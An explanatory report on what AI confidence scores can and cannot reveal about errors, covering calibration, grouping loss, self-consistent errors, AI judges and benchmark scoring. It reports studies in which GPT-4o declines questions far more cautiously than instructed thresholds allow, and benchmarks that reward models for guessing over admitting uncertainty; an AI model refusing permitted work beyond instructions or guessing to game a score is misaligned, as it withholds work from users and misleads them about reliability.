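AUROC is hard to estimate for very accurate models because the calculation depends on having errors to compare with correct answers. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, a pilot study from 2026, reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. But GPT-5 was right in 94.4% of 108 cases, so its figure is based on only six wrong answers, while GPT-5 nano's is based on 31. If GPT-5 had given one of those six a high score instead of a low one, its AUROC could have dropped by more than 0.1. GPT-5.5 did so well that its AUROC could not be computed. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* has no figure for GPT-6 Sol on one of its question sets for the same reason.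 On the other set it reports 0.782, with an interval from 0.638 to 0.909, which ranges from slightly useful to excellent. An organisation whose system is right 99% of the time would have to check about 5,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 50 errors, and until then it would know rather little about how well its scores detect them.

### Can the model do the sorting itself?

If a model has an internal signal of its own reliability, it might use that signal to withhold doubtful answers without an external threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models act on such a signal at all.

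In the first round, GPT-4o answered 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. It got 63.7% right, and the probability of its chosen option, rescaled using separate questions, had an AUROC of 0.90 for separating right answers from wrong ones. In the second round, the same questions had a fifth option, to decline, and GPT-4o was told to play it safe rather than risk an error. It declined 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second, and had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty or subject. It switched from mostly declining to mostly answering at a confidence of about 77%.

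A correlation like this could have some other cause, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they changed the hidden states of Gemma 3, an open model. They collected 25 questions that it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence, then subtracted the average hidden state of the low-confidence group from that of the high-confidence group. Because all 50 answers were right, the resulting direction represents confidence and not accuracy. They added this direction to the hidden state, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that an internal confidence signal causes the model to answer or decline.

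There is weaker evidence that models decline the questions they would get wrong. When GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Applying an external threshold to its token probabilities should have worked far better. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 implies that the 43% of answers with the highest scores would be about 94% correct. This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because the instruction also suggested that some questions might have no correct option. Pushing Gemma's confidence up or down changed how often it answered much more than it changed its accuracy on the questions it answered, which went from 59.2% to 53.7%.

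Telling the model which threshold to use doesn't solve this. In the last part of the study, the researchers told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated percentage. GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. When its measured confidence was 80%, it declined to answer half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%. Other models deviated in other ways, and Gemma largely ignored the first version of the instruction.

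Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. Yet in all four models they helped to predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities. Stated confidence can therefore be a better guide to whether a model will decline a question than to whether its answer is right. The researchers could predict both kinds of confidence from Gemma's hidden state just before the answer, but that state predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Alves and Vermeersch's probe reached 0.88 using the state after the complete answer, on questions whose answers were in a passage given to the model.

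## Why can a score not settle whether one particular output is wrong?

Nearly every group of outputs with the same confidence score contains both right and wrong ones. In the invoice batch, 120 of the 200 totals scored 0.60 are right and 40 of the 800 totals scored 0.95 are wrong, even though every score is accurate. A reviewer who rejected all the totals scored 0.60 without opening the invoices would be wrong about 60% of them.

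The reviewer can still use the score to judge how suspicious to be. Without the scores, the odds that a total is wrong are 120 to 880, or about 1 to 7. For a total scored 0.60, the odds are 80 to 120, or 2 to 3, nearly five times as high. For a total scored 0.95, they are 40 to 760, or 1 to 19, less than half the starting odds.

The same reasoning applies to any calibrated score between 0 and 1, because some of the outputs that share it must be right and some wrong. A calibrated score of exactly 0 or 1 would show whether an output is wrong, but nobody can confirm from a sample that a score of 1 is calibrated. If someone finds no errors in 300 outputs scored 1, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

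### What the score hides

Dey and colleagues give an example in which a calibrated score does not reflect an obvious pattern in the errors. Every answer in a batch has a score of 0.8, and 80% are right. The other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. Like the constant score of 0.88 for the invoices, this score has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. A reviewer who has noticed the pattern could find every error by picking out the answers that involve converting times, but the score would not help.

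To separate what rescaling can fix from what it can't, Dey and colleagues split the squared risk, which is the expected Brier score, into three parts. Let $Z$ stand for everything available about a question and its answer, $m(Z)$ for the chance that the answer is right given all of that, and $q(S)$ for the share of right answers among those with score $S$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-S)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid Z)\big]}_{\text{outcome noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(m(Z)\mid S)\big]}_{\text{hidden information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(S-q(S))^2\big]}_{\text{mapping error}}$$

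Outcome noise is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who uses everything in $Z$. Hidden information measures how much the chance of being right varies among answers with the same score. Mapping error is ordinary miscalibration. Suppose the system had originally scored every answer in the example 0.9, and someone then corrected the scores to 0.8:

| | All answers scored 0.9 | All answers scored 0.8 |
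|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden information | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mapping error | 0.01 | 0 |
| Squared risk | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Outcome noise is zero because anyone who can tell which answers involve a time conversion knows which ones are wrong. The chance of being right is 1 for four-fifths of the answers and 0 for the rest, so its variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. Correcting the score from 0.9 to 0.8 removes only the mapping error of $(0.9-0.8)^2 = 0.01$. The new score is still 0.8 too high for every time conversion and 0.2 too low for every other answer, and these errors cancel out in the average.

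The invoice scores have no mapping error, so their whole Brier score of 0.086 consists of outcome noise and hidden information. The split between the two depends on what a reviewer can see besides the scores. For a reviewer who has the invoices, all of it is hidden information, because the invoices show which totals are right. If the reviewer knew only the weekday each invoice arrived, almost all of it would probably be noise.

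Dey and colleagues measured this loss in four small language models. They trained predictors of correctness on the models' hidden states and answer probabilities, then compressed each predictor's output into a function of the model's original score that kept the scores in order. The compressed version had a clearly worse Brier score in five of eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.010 to 0.017. For comparison, the invoice scores improve on a constant score by 0.0196. The hidden states gave a clear improvement in only two of the eight combinations over a predictor that used the probabilities of all the answer options. So some of the lost information was probably in the model's ordinary output and disappeared when the system reduced that output to one number.

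Another name for the hidden information is grouping loss: the information about correctness lost when outputs with different chances of being right receive the same score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2023), in *Beyond calibration: estimating the grouping loss of modern neural networks*, write $Q$ for the chance of the outcome given everything about the case, and $C$ for the average of $Q$ among cases with the same score. For squared loss and a yes-or-no outcome, grouping loss is

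$$\text{GL} = \mathbb{E}\big[(C-Q)^2\big]$$

Their example is a classifier that gives a group of patients a 0.6 probability of cancer. 60% of the group have cancer, so the score is calibrated. But the group could be made up of two equal halves, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do.

Suppose 100 of the 200 invoice totals scored 0.60 come from one-page invoices and are all correct, while the other 100 come from invoices with several subtotals and only 20 are correct. Overall, 120 of the 200 totals are still correct, but a reviewer who sorted the invoices by layout could find all 80 errors by opening 100 invoices instead of 200.

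Nobody can observe $Q$ for a single case, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide cases with similar scores into groups by their features and compare the share of correct outputs in each group. If cases scored 0.7 divide into two equal groups with 60% and 80% correct, the grouping loss at that score is at least $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The method corrects for chance differences between small groups and for differences caused by putting unequal scores in one bin. It doesn't measure variation within the groups, so a low estimate doesn't show that the grouping loss is low.

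Language models have the same problem. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored each answer by how well it agreed with repeated answers to the same question. Overall, the scores were close to the share of right answers. They were satisfactory for Americans and French people but far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. A reviewer who relied on the score for one of those people would be misled, even though the scores were accurate on average.

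Grouping loss was modest on average. Chen and colleagues tested two models, two ways of scoring and three types of question, and in all twelve combinations they detected less grouping loss than ordinary calibration loss. Their estimate is a minimum, so the true grouping loss may be larger. They improved the scores by recalibrating them separately for each group, but this requires someone to know which groups matter, or to have enough marked answers for an algorithm to find them.

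### Is an output's real probability just 0 or 1?

An extracted total is already right or wrong when it reaches the reviewer, and a better predictor could determine which. But a confidence score of 0.60 isn't a mistake just because it falls between 0 and 1.

Dawid (2014) argues in *On Individual Risk* that a probability for a single case depends on the information used to assign it. In a place where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, since it rains on half the days. A forecaster who uses the pattern to give 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days is calibrated too. The second forecaster is far more useful, but 50% is the correct probability for someone who knows only how often it rains.

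Dawid also writes that when a less informed forecaster gives the same value to a set of cases, a better informed forecaster's values for those cases will differ from one another but, over many cases, average to that same value. A reviewer who opened the 200 invoices with a score of 0.60 would replace 120 of the scores with 1 and 80 with 0, and the average would still be 0.60. This holds even if everything is predetermined, because a person who has only the score still lacks the information that determines the outcome.

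So the score is limited by the information it carries, even though the output itself may be easy to judge. A reviewer who compares the extracted total with the amount due on the invoice uses information that the score doesn't contain. That comparison can settle whether the total is wrong for that invoice, if the reviewer reads it correctly. Developers can also bring the system's scores closer to 0 and 1 by giving it more information.

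An output belongs to many groups, and their averages can give different probabilities that it is right. For example, a total with a score of 0.95 might come from a supplier whose totals are right only 70% of the time and be in a currency for which 99% are right. All three figures can be accurate averages. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference class problem. Dawid illustrates it with the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. An insurer could look at people of Sam's age and sex, then at those who also share his smoking and drinking habits, and so on. Each added detail can change the figure and leaves fewer people to calculate it from, until Sam is the only one left.

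The problem also occurs with established methods in medicine. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviewed cases in which valid prediction methods gave the same patient very different risks because they used different risk factors. More data of the same kind would not show which figure is the patient's own, because data can only provide averages over large enough groups (*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, 2022). *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) similarly concludes that, unless prediction is perfect, risk scores used in decisions about people are calibrated for some of the groups each person belongs to and not for others.

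Not everyone regards this as a problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that people construct probabilities, so we shouldn't expect each event to have one true probability. On either view, the score a reviewer sees depends on how someone has described and grouped the output, and a different description can give a different score.

### Guarantees for single cases

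Statisticians have asked whether a method could guarantee accuracy for each case, not just on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, say by 10 to 15 mmHg. Existing methods can ensure that the ranges contain the true value for at least 95% of patients on average. These methods use a separate set of past patients to find how far off each prediction was, then set a margin wide enough to cover about 95% of those errors. But the ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients.

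No method can give a useful guarantee for each individual patient without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that, if patients' characteristics vary continuously, such a guarantee requires ranges of infinite expected width. This is because the past data contain nobody exactly like the new patient. Unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly, we cannot use other patients' results to rule out any response from the new one.

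One compromise is to guarantee 95% accuracy for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A crude way to do this is to make the ranges so wide that they miss for only 0.5% of patients overall. Even if all the misses fell in one tenth of the patients, the error rate in that tenth would be 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than this if it must work for every possible group and every possible distribution of data. Guarantees are more practical when they are limited to certain groups, such as patients who are similar to one another by some measure.

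These results concern ranges for a numerical value, whereas an output is either right or wrong. Barber (2020) studies yes-or-no outcomes in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* She proves that any interval for the probability of an outcome, given a case's features, has a minimum width if the interval is valid without assumptions about the data. Perez-Lebel and colleagues cite this work when they say that guarantees for individuals are impossible in general.

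*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited predictions about Alzheimer's disease and found that ranges that reached their target on average fell short for high-risk patients in 57 of the 68 combinations examined. For example, ranges with a 90% target contained the true value for only 83% of the patients with more severe dementia ratings. Calibrating separately for each group did not reliably solve the problem. With a 95% target, ranges calibrated this way contained the true value for only 58% of people with two copies of an APOE gene variant, although that figure is uncertain (interval 51% to 78%).

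Predictions for individual outputs can still be good. Most prediction methods rely on the assumption that similar cases turn out similarly, which is often reasonable. But the assumption can fail for a particular invoice, for instance because its layout is new, and the reviewer cannot tell from the score whether it has.

### Where the error is

Even if a low score correctly signals an error, it doesn't show the reviewer where the error is. If a paragraph of five claims has a single score, the reviewer still has to check all five.

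Scores for smaller parts of an output can help. Chen and colleagues illustrate their goal with a short biography of Albert Einstein, in which colours mark how doubtful each sentence is. The biography wrongly places his childhood in Ulm and his doctoral dissertation in Berlin; he grew up in Munich and took his doctorate in Zurich. SelfCheckGPT, one of the methods they test, can produce such sentence scores. It asks the model the same question several more times, and a second model estimates how strongly each new answer contradicts each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is 1 minus the average of these estimates. Sentence scores narrow the search, but they require several extra answers, and the reviewer still has to find the wrong word or number within a sentence.

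An output can also have a correct result and a faulty explanation. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts separately checked each question, reference answer and explanation in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used 2,500-question test of advanced AI models. Among the items that did not pass the first check, about half of the reference answers were valid, but invalid explanations outnumbered valid ones. These were test items, not AI outputs, but a single score for an AI system's answer and explanation together likewise wouldn't show which of them to correct.

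### What is missing

*HLE-Verified* includes a category for incomplete answers, which leave out a required case, a condition or one part of a multi-part result. Such an answer can be accurate in everything it states. For example, a system might extract payment terms of "30 days" from an invoice that also offers a 2% discount for payment within 10 days. The 30 days are correct, but a company that relies on the output will miss the discount.

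Average token probability is a particularly poor guide to omissions. If an output leaves out a discount, there is no token for it whose low probability could reduce the score. Repeated runs can do better. If the discount appears in three of five runs, the disagreement shows that something is uncertain. A probe trained on answers that people marked as complete or incomplete could also learn to recognise omissions. But if people marked answers as right whenever the stated facts were right, even a high, well-calibrated score doesn't show that an answer is complete.

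### Why the score is low

A low score can have causes other than an error in the output. The document may be hard to read, the question may be ambiguous or difficult, or the model may be sensitive to the exact wording of the request. Two 2026 studies provide evidence about some of these causes.

Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam and compared the models' stated confidence before and after. On the items with errors in the question itself, every model they tested became more confident, by an average of 1.8 to 11.1 points out of 100 depending on the model. Average confidence hardly changed over the full set, where most questions had stayed the same. The repairs therefore probably caused the increase, although some may have made the question easier as well as clearer. This suggests that some of the models' doubt had come from faults in the questions, but the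 effect was too small for a reviewer to identify a faulty question from its score, especially with the model whose confidence rose by less than two points.

The repairs also changed which answers counted as wrong. On items where the experts had corrected the question or the reference answer, GPT-5.2's measured accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Some of the answers originally marked wrong may have been right but differed from a wrong reference. The increase may be somewhat inflated, because the checking process used AI models to find suspicious items and suggest repairs. Still, a reviewer who finds a high score on an answer marked wrong should consider that the answer might have been marked incorrectly.

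In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined whether signs of low confidence reflect how hard a problem is. They measured difficulty by the share of other models that got the problem wrong. For one of the signs, they reworded a problem in seven ways that kept its meaning, for example by reordering the facts or translating it into Chinese. They then calculated the share of the 21 possible pairs of the model's answers that disagreed.

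On two sets of mathematics problems, this inconsistency had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.56 with difficulty, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. Among problems the model answered correctly, the correlations were still 0.42 and 0.55. So a model tends to be less consistent on hard problems even when its answer is right, and some low scores reflect the difficulty of the task more than a fault in the answer. Token-level uncertainty had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.15 with difficulty on correctly answered problems.

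These relationships are moderate, and measured difficulty depends on which models are compared. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on one problem set but only 0.52 on the other.

Two examples from the model Qwen3-8B show that inconsistency across rewordings of a problem can be misleading about a single answer. On a problem about complex numbers that three-quarters of the models got wrong, Qwen3-8B's original answer was right. Across seven rewordings, it chose the right option twice and the same wrong option three times, and gave no usable answer twice. The resulting inconsistency of 0.81 would normally suggest an error. On an easy problem, asking for $(x+2)^2$ given that $\sqrt{x+2}=2$, its original answer was wrong, but its answers to all seven rewordings agreed, so the inconsistency was 0.

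In the easy example, the seven answers agreed on the right option, and the original answer differed from all of them. The inconsistency figure measures only how far the seven agree with one another, so it left out that difference, which was the most useful evidence the system had collected.

The right response to a low score also depends on its cause. If a scan is unreadable, someone needs to get a better copy, and if the question is ambiguous, someone needs to rewrite it. If the problem is too hard for the model, a stronger model may help. Bao and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with the average of two smaller models on 200 problems in four bands of difficulty. GPT-5.4 raised accuracy from 23% to 69% in the second-hardest band and from 0% to 33% in the hardest, but on the easiest problems it scored 94% against the smaller models' 100%. Passing doubtful outputs to a stronger model therefore works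 best for problems of intermediate difficulty.

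## Why do some wrong outputs get the highest scores?

A confident error is a wrong output with a high score, like the 40 wrong invoice totals scored 0.95. Some confident errors occur even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, but many occur because whatever led the model to the wrong answer also made it favour that answer strongly. Most confidence scores measure how strongly a model favours one answer over the alternatives, so these wrong answers get high scores.

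### Guesses and repeated mistakes

Language models would make factual errors even if they learned only from true text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove this for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose someone mixes statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones, and uses the model to sort them by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. Then

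$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of false statements among those the model writes, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ is a form of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is small too, because each person has one true date and 364 false ones. So a model that can't recognise true birthdays must write false ones.

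Unlike spelling, birthdays don't follow patterns that a model can learn. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of them wrong.

This explains why models make errors, but not why some errors get high scores. A model with no information about a birthday should spread its probability over many dates, so whichever date it writes will have a low token probability, and another run will probably produce a different one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that confidently gave three different titles, all wrong, when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Despite the confident wording, a score based on agreement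 between runs would have been low.

That kind of score fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They had models answer trivia and science questions once in the normal way and 15 more times with some randomness. A wrong answer counted as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then measured how well several scores separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and, in a separate test, from all other errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of questions:

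| Source of the score | AUROC, other errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The same model, asked whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's hidden state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on the hidden states of two models | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. If all 16 answers agree, even if they are wrong, no correct answer can look more certain. The other rows are more informative because token probabilities and probes also did worse on these errors, even though they don't depend on repeated runs.

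Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases introduced in later stages of training, but they didn't establish the cause. The first explanation would fit the high scores well. If a false claim appears often in the training text, the model learns to give it a high probability, just as it does with a true one. Agreement between runs shows that an answer is stable, but a well-learned mistake is stable too.

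Making models larger doesn't seem to solve the problem. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly with size, while other errors became much rarer. The errors that remain in a larger model may therefore be harder, on average, to detect from their scores.

The last row of the table shows the study's most successful remedy. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden state, and took a weighted average of the scores from both models' probes. This works because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.83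 to 0.84 or 0.85, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.88. The method needs marked answers for training and access to both models' hidden states.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them inside longer prompts. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, which contains a few spelling mistakes, a student called Bob answers questions from his cleverer friend Alice. The model now got some of the questions wrong.

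For each certainty measure, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of wrong answers still scored above it, whether they measured certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, or semantic entropy. A 27-billion-parameter model did no better than the 9-billion-parameter model from the same family.

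Role-play might explain the confident errors under the Bob prompt, but not those under the child's request for help, which gives no reason to answer badly. The Bob prompt mentions that most students get at most three out of four questions right, so a model that continues the story might write a weaker student's answer with high confidence. Random noise is not a good explanation either, because many of the same questions produced confident errors under both prompts. For Llama on one set of questions, the overlap was 27%, against less than 4% for randomly chosen errors.

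In a follow-up paper, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by whether the model could otherwise give the right answer and by how certain it was. To check the first distinction, they shifted the model's hidden states in a direction meant to make its answers more factual, which should help only if the model has the correct information. The shift removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, and less than 8% of those on the rest. The distinction therefore seems real, though most errors of both kinds remained.

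Depending on the model and prompt, 9% to 43% of the errors on questions the model could answer had high certainty. Some existing methods for reducing errors worked well on average but did disproportionately badly on these high-certainty errors. A probe trained to detect them outperformed the general methods by only 1 to 5%. Both studies tested models with at most 27 billion parameters on short factual questions, so they show that these errors exist but not how common they are in the products organisations use today.

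### Missing definitions

Sometimes the model reads its input correctly, but the input lacks information needed for the right answer. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a distribution contract that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the definition, the distributor doesn't have to report a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. When a model is given only the reporting clause, nothing in its input indicates that "Trademarks" has a special meaning. GPT-5.6 Terra got the question wrong until it was given the definition.

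To study such cases under controlled conditions, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and had a model draft multiple-choice questions with four options. Some questions turned on a common word with a new meaning, some on an invented word, and some on a word in its usual sense. On 456 questions without definitions, the models made these shares of errors:

| Type of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
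|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word in its usual sense | 14.8% | 4.2% |

The familiar words caused more errors than the invented ones, probably because they suggest a plausible but wrong reading.

Wu and Xiao then tested whether three signals could pick out DeepSeek's errors on the 456 questions: disagreement among ten repeated answers, the entropy of the options chosen in those answers, and the model's stated confidence. All three had an AUROC of about 0.62 overall. They were weakest on common words with new meanings, where DeepSeek made the most errors. On those questions, the two signals from repeated answers fell to 0.56 and stated confidence fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

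These came from a larger set of 761 questions, on which DeepSeek's first answer was wrong 229 times. In 93 of those cases, all ten repeated answers were the same wrong option. Taking the majority answer corrected only 38% of the errors.

Confidence scores became much more useful once the model had the missing information. Wu and Xiao measured this with Jev, the decision model from the moderation tests, rather than with DeepSeek. Without a definition, Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 on both the invented vocabularies and real contracts. With a short explanation that another model had written from the source, the AUROC rose to 0.82 on the vocabularies and 0.87 on the contracts. The explanation also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the improvement doesn't prove that its confidence got better at detecting the same errors. It does suggest that a score can work well on questions with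 complete information but poorly on similar questions without it.

The better remedy is to supply the definition. Giving DeepSeek the source's own wording raised its accuracy on the 761 questions from 70% to 97%. The model can't work out a special meaning it has never seen, so asking it to explain the term before answering raised accuracy only to 71%. Its explanations corrected 86 answers but spoiled 79.

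In real contracts, definitions helped less. They raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 79% to 84%, correcting 163 of 320 errors but turning 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to exhibits or other clauses, which may also be missing. An organisation also has to find the definition first. Many systems search a long document for relevant passages and show the model only those. In Wu and Xiao's tests on contracts, these passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

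Models drafted most of the questions and reference answers. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, most of them chosen because two checking models had disagreed with the stored answer, and found 14 invalid or poorly supported. Removing those 14 barely changed the results, but nobody has checked most of the other questions. Wu and Xiao designed the questions to expose this problem, so the error rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

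### Correct readings of wrong documents

Suppose a supplier types 1,520.00 on an invoice instead of the agreed 1,250.00. The print is clear, so the system copies 1,520.00 with a token probability close to 1, and every repeated run gives the same figure. The output is correct under the marking rule for the invoice batch because it matches the amount due on the invoice, but the company will still overpay by 270.00. The high score is accurate about what the invoice contains, but to find out what the company owes, someone has to compare the invoice with other information, such as the order.

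Tests that compare an output with its source have the same limit. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a study of AI judges. (A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement from a language model.) The instructions tell the judge to look for claims that contradict the supplied document or that it doesn't support, even if those claims might be true in the real world. A summary that repeats a false statement from the document should therefore pass, so a judge that gives it a 0.95 probability of passing has made no mistake. A summary that corrects the statement without saying so should fail.

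### Judges that are confidently wrong

A model that judges another model's output can also be wrong with high confidence. Liu and colleagues tested six judges on 9,852 items from six existing datasets. Which items contained errors was already known, either from human annotators or from the way the dataset was made. The items covered five types of hallucination: contradicting known facts, fabricating facts, departing from a supplied source, self-contradiction, and failing to follow instructions. Five of the judges, including Jev, were decision models. The sixth, GPT-6 Sol, wrote its own probability estimates. Confidence here means the probability of the verdict the judge chose, so it ranges from 0.5 to 1.

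For some judges, errors were most frequent at the very top of the scale. These are averages over the five types:

| Judge | Share of verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or more | Share of its errors in that range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 88% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 47% |
| Clef | 25% | 10% |

The other three decision models made between 10% and 30% of their errors in that range.

Most of GPT-6 Sol's errors are at the top of the confidence scale because most of its verdicts are there. Verdicts with high confidence were still wrong less often. GPT-6 Luna, for example, was right in 77% of its verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more, and the table implies that it was right in only about half of the rest. A threshold of 0.9 would accept two-thirds of Luna's verdicts, and nearly one in four of those would be wrong. The same threshold would let through few of Clef's errors but leave three-quarters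 of its verdicts for someone to review. Averaged over the types, the AUROC of the judges' confidence ranged only from 0.67 for Luna to 0.73 for the best judge, so Clef's advantage at 0.9 comes largely from using the top of the scale less often.

For every decision model, the same confidence score also corresponded to different accuracy on different types of hallucination. The most extreme case was Luna's test of whether a response departed from its source, where fewer than half of its verdicts were right at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95. Luna found 98% of the responses with such errors, but it also flagged 70% of the faithful ones. A judge that applies a criterion too strictly will repeat the same mistake, often with high confidence. On average, the decision models' confidence was least informative about instruction-following (AUROC 0.64) and most informative about fabricated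 facts (0.75). The types came from different datasets, so some of these differences may come from the length or subject of the texts.

A judge adds little if it makes the same mistake as the model it is checking. The clearest case is a model that judges its own answers. Tan and colleagues found that asking the same model whether its answer was true detected ordinary errors moderately well and self-consistent ones much less well. A model that has learned a false fact will tend to use it both to answer the question and to check the answer.

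A different model may help, depending on why the first one was wrong. Tan and colleagues found that two models rarely shared self-consistent errors, but Wu and Xiao found a large overlap in errors on questions with missing definitions. Of the questions GPT-6 Astra got wrong, DeepSeek also got 78% wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors had been independent. The results differ partly because Tan and colleagues counted only cases where the second model consistently repeated the same error, while Wu and Xiao counted any wrong answer to the same question. The causes of the errors also differ. Two models may have learned different false facts, but if a passage leaves out a definition, every model that reads it lacks the same information.

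Liu and colleagues also found that judges' errors overlap most on the hardest tasks. They compared GPT-6 Sol with Perplexity's decision model, the best decision model overall. Among the items that at least one of the two got wrong, the share that both got wrong was 13% when checking responses against a source and 50% when looking for self-contradictions.

The researchers then tried passing the strongest decision model's least confident verdicts to other decision models. This raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on items with the error and the accuracy on items without it, by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points for three of the error types. There was no gain for self-contradictions and no clear gain for instruction-following. This procedure cannot correct errors among the strongest model's most confident verdicts because it leaves those verdicts unchanged.

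### Rewards for guessing

Developers could reduce some of these errors by training models to decline to answer more often, but the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model with even a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that, of ten influential tests, nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only a little.

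Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show what this does to a ranking:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it was wrong nearly four times as often.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state the scoring rule in the question and to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and declining costs nothing, a model with a chance $p$ of being right should answer only if

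$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The researchers told four leading models about such penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

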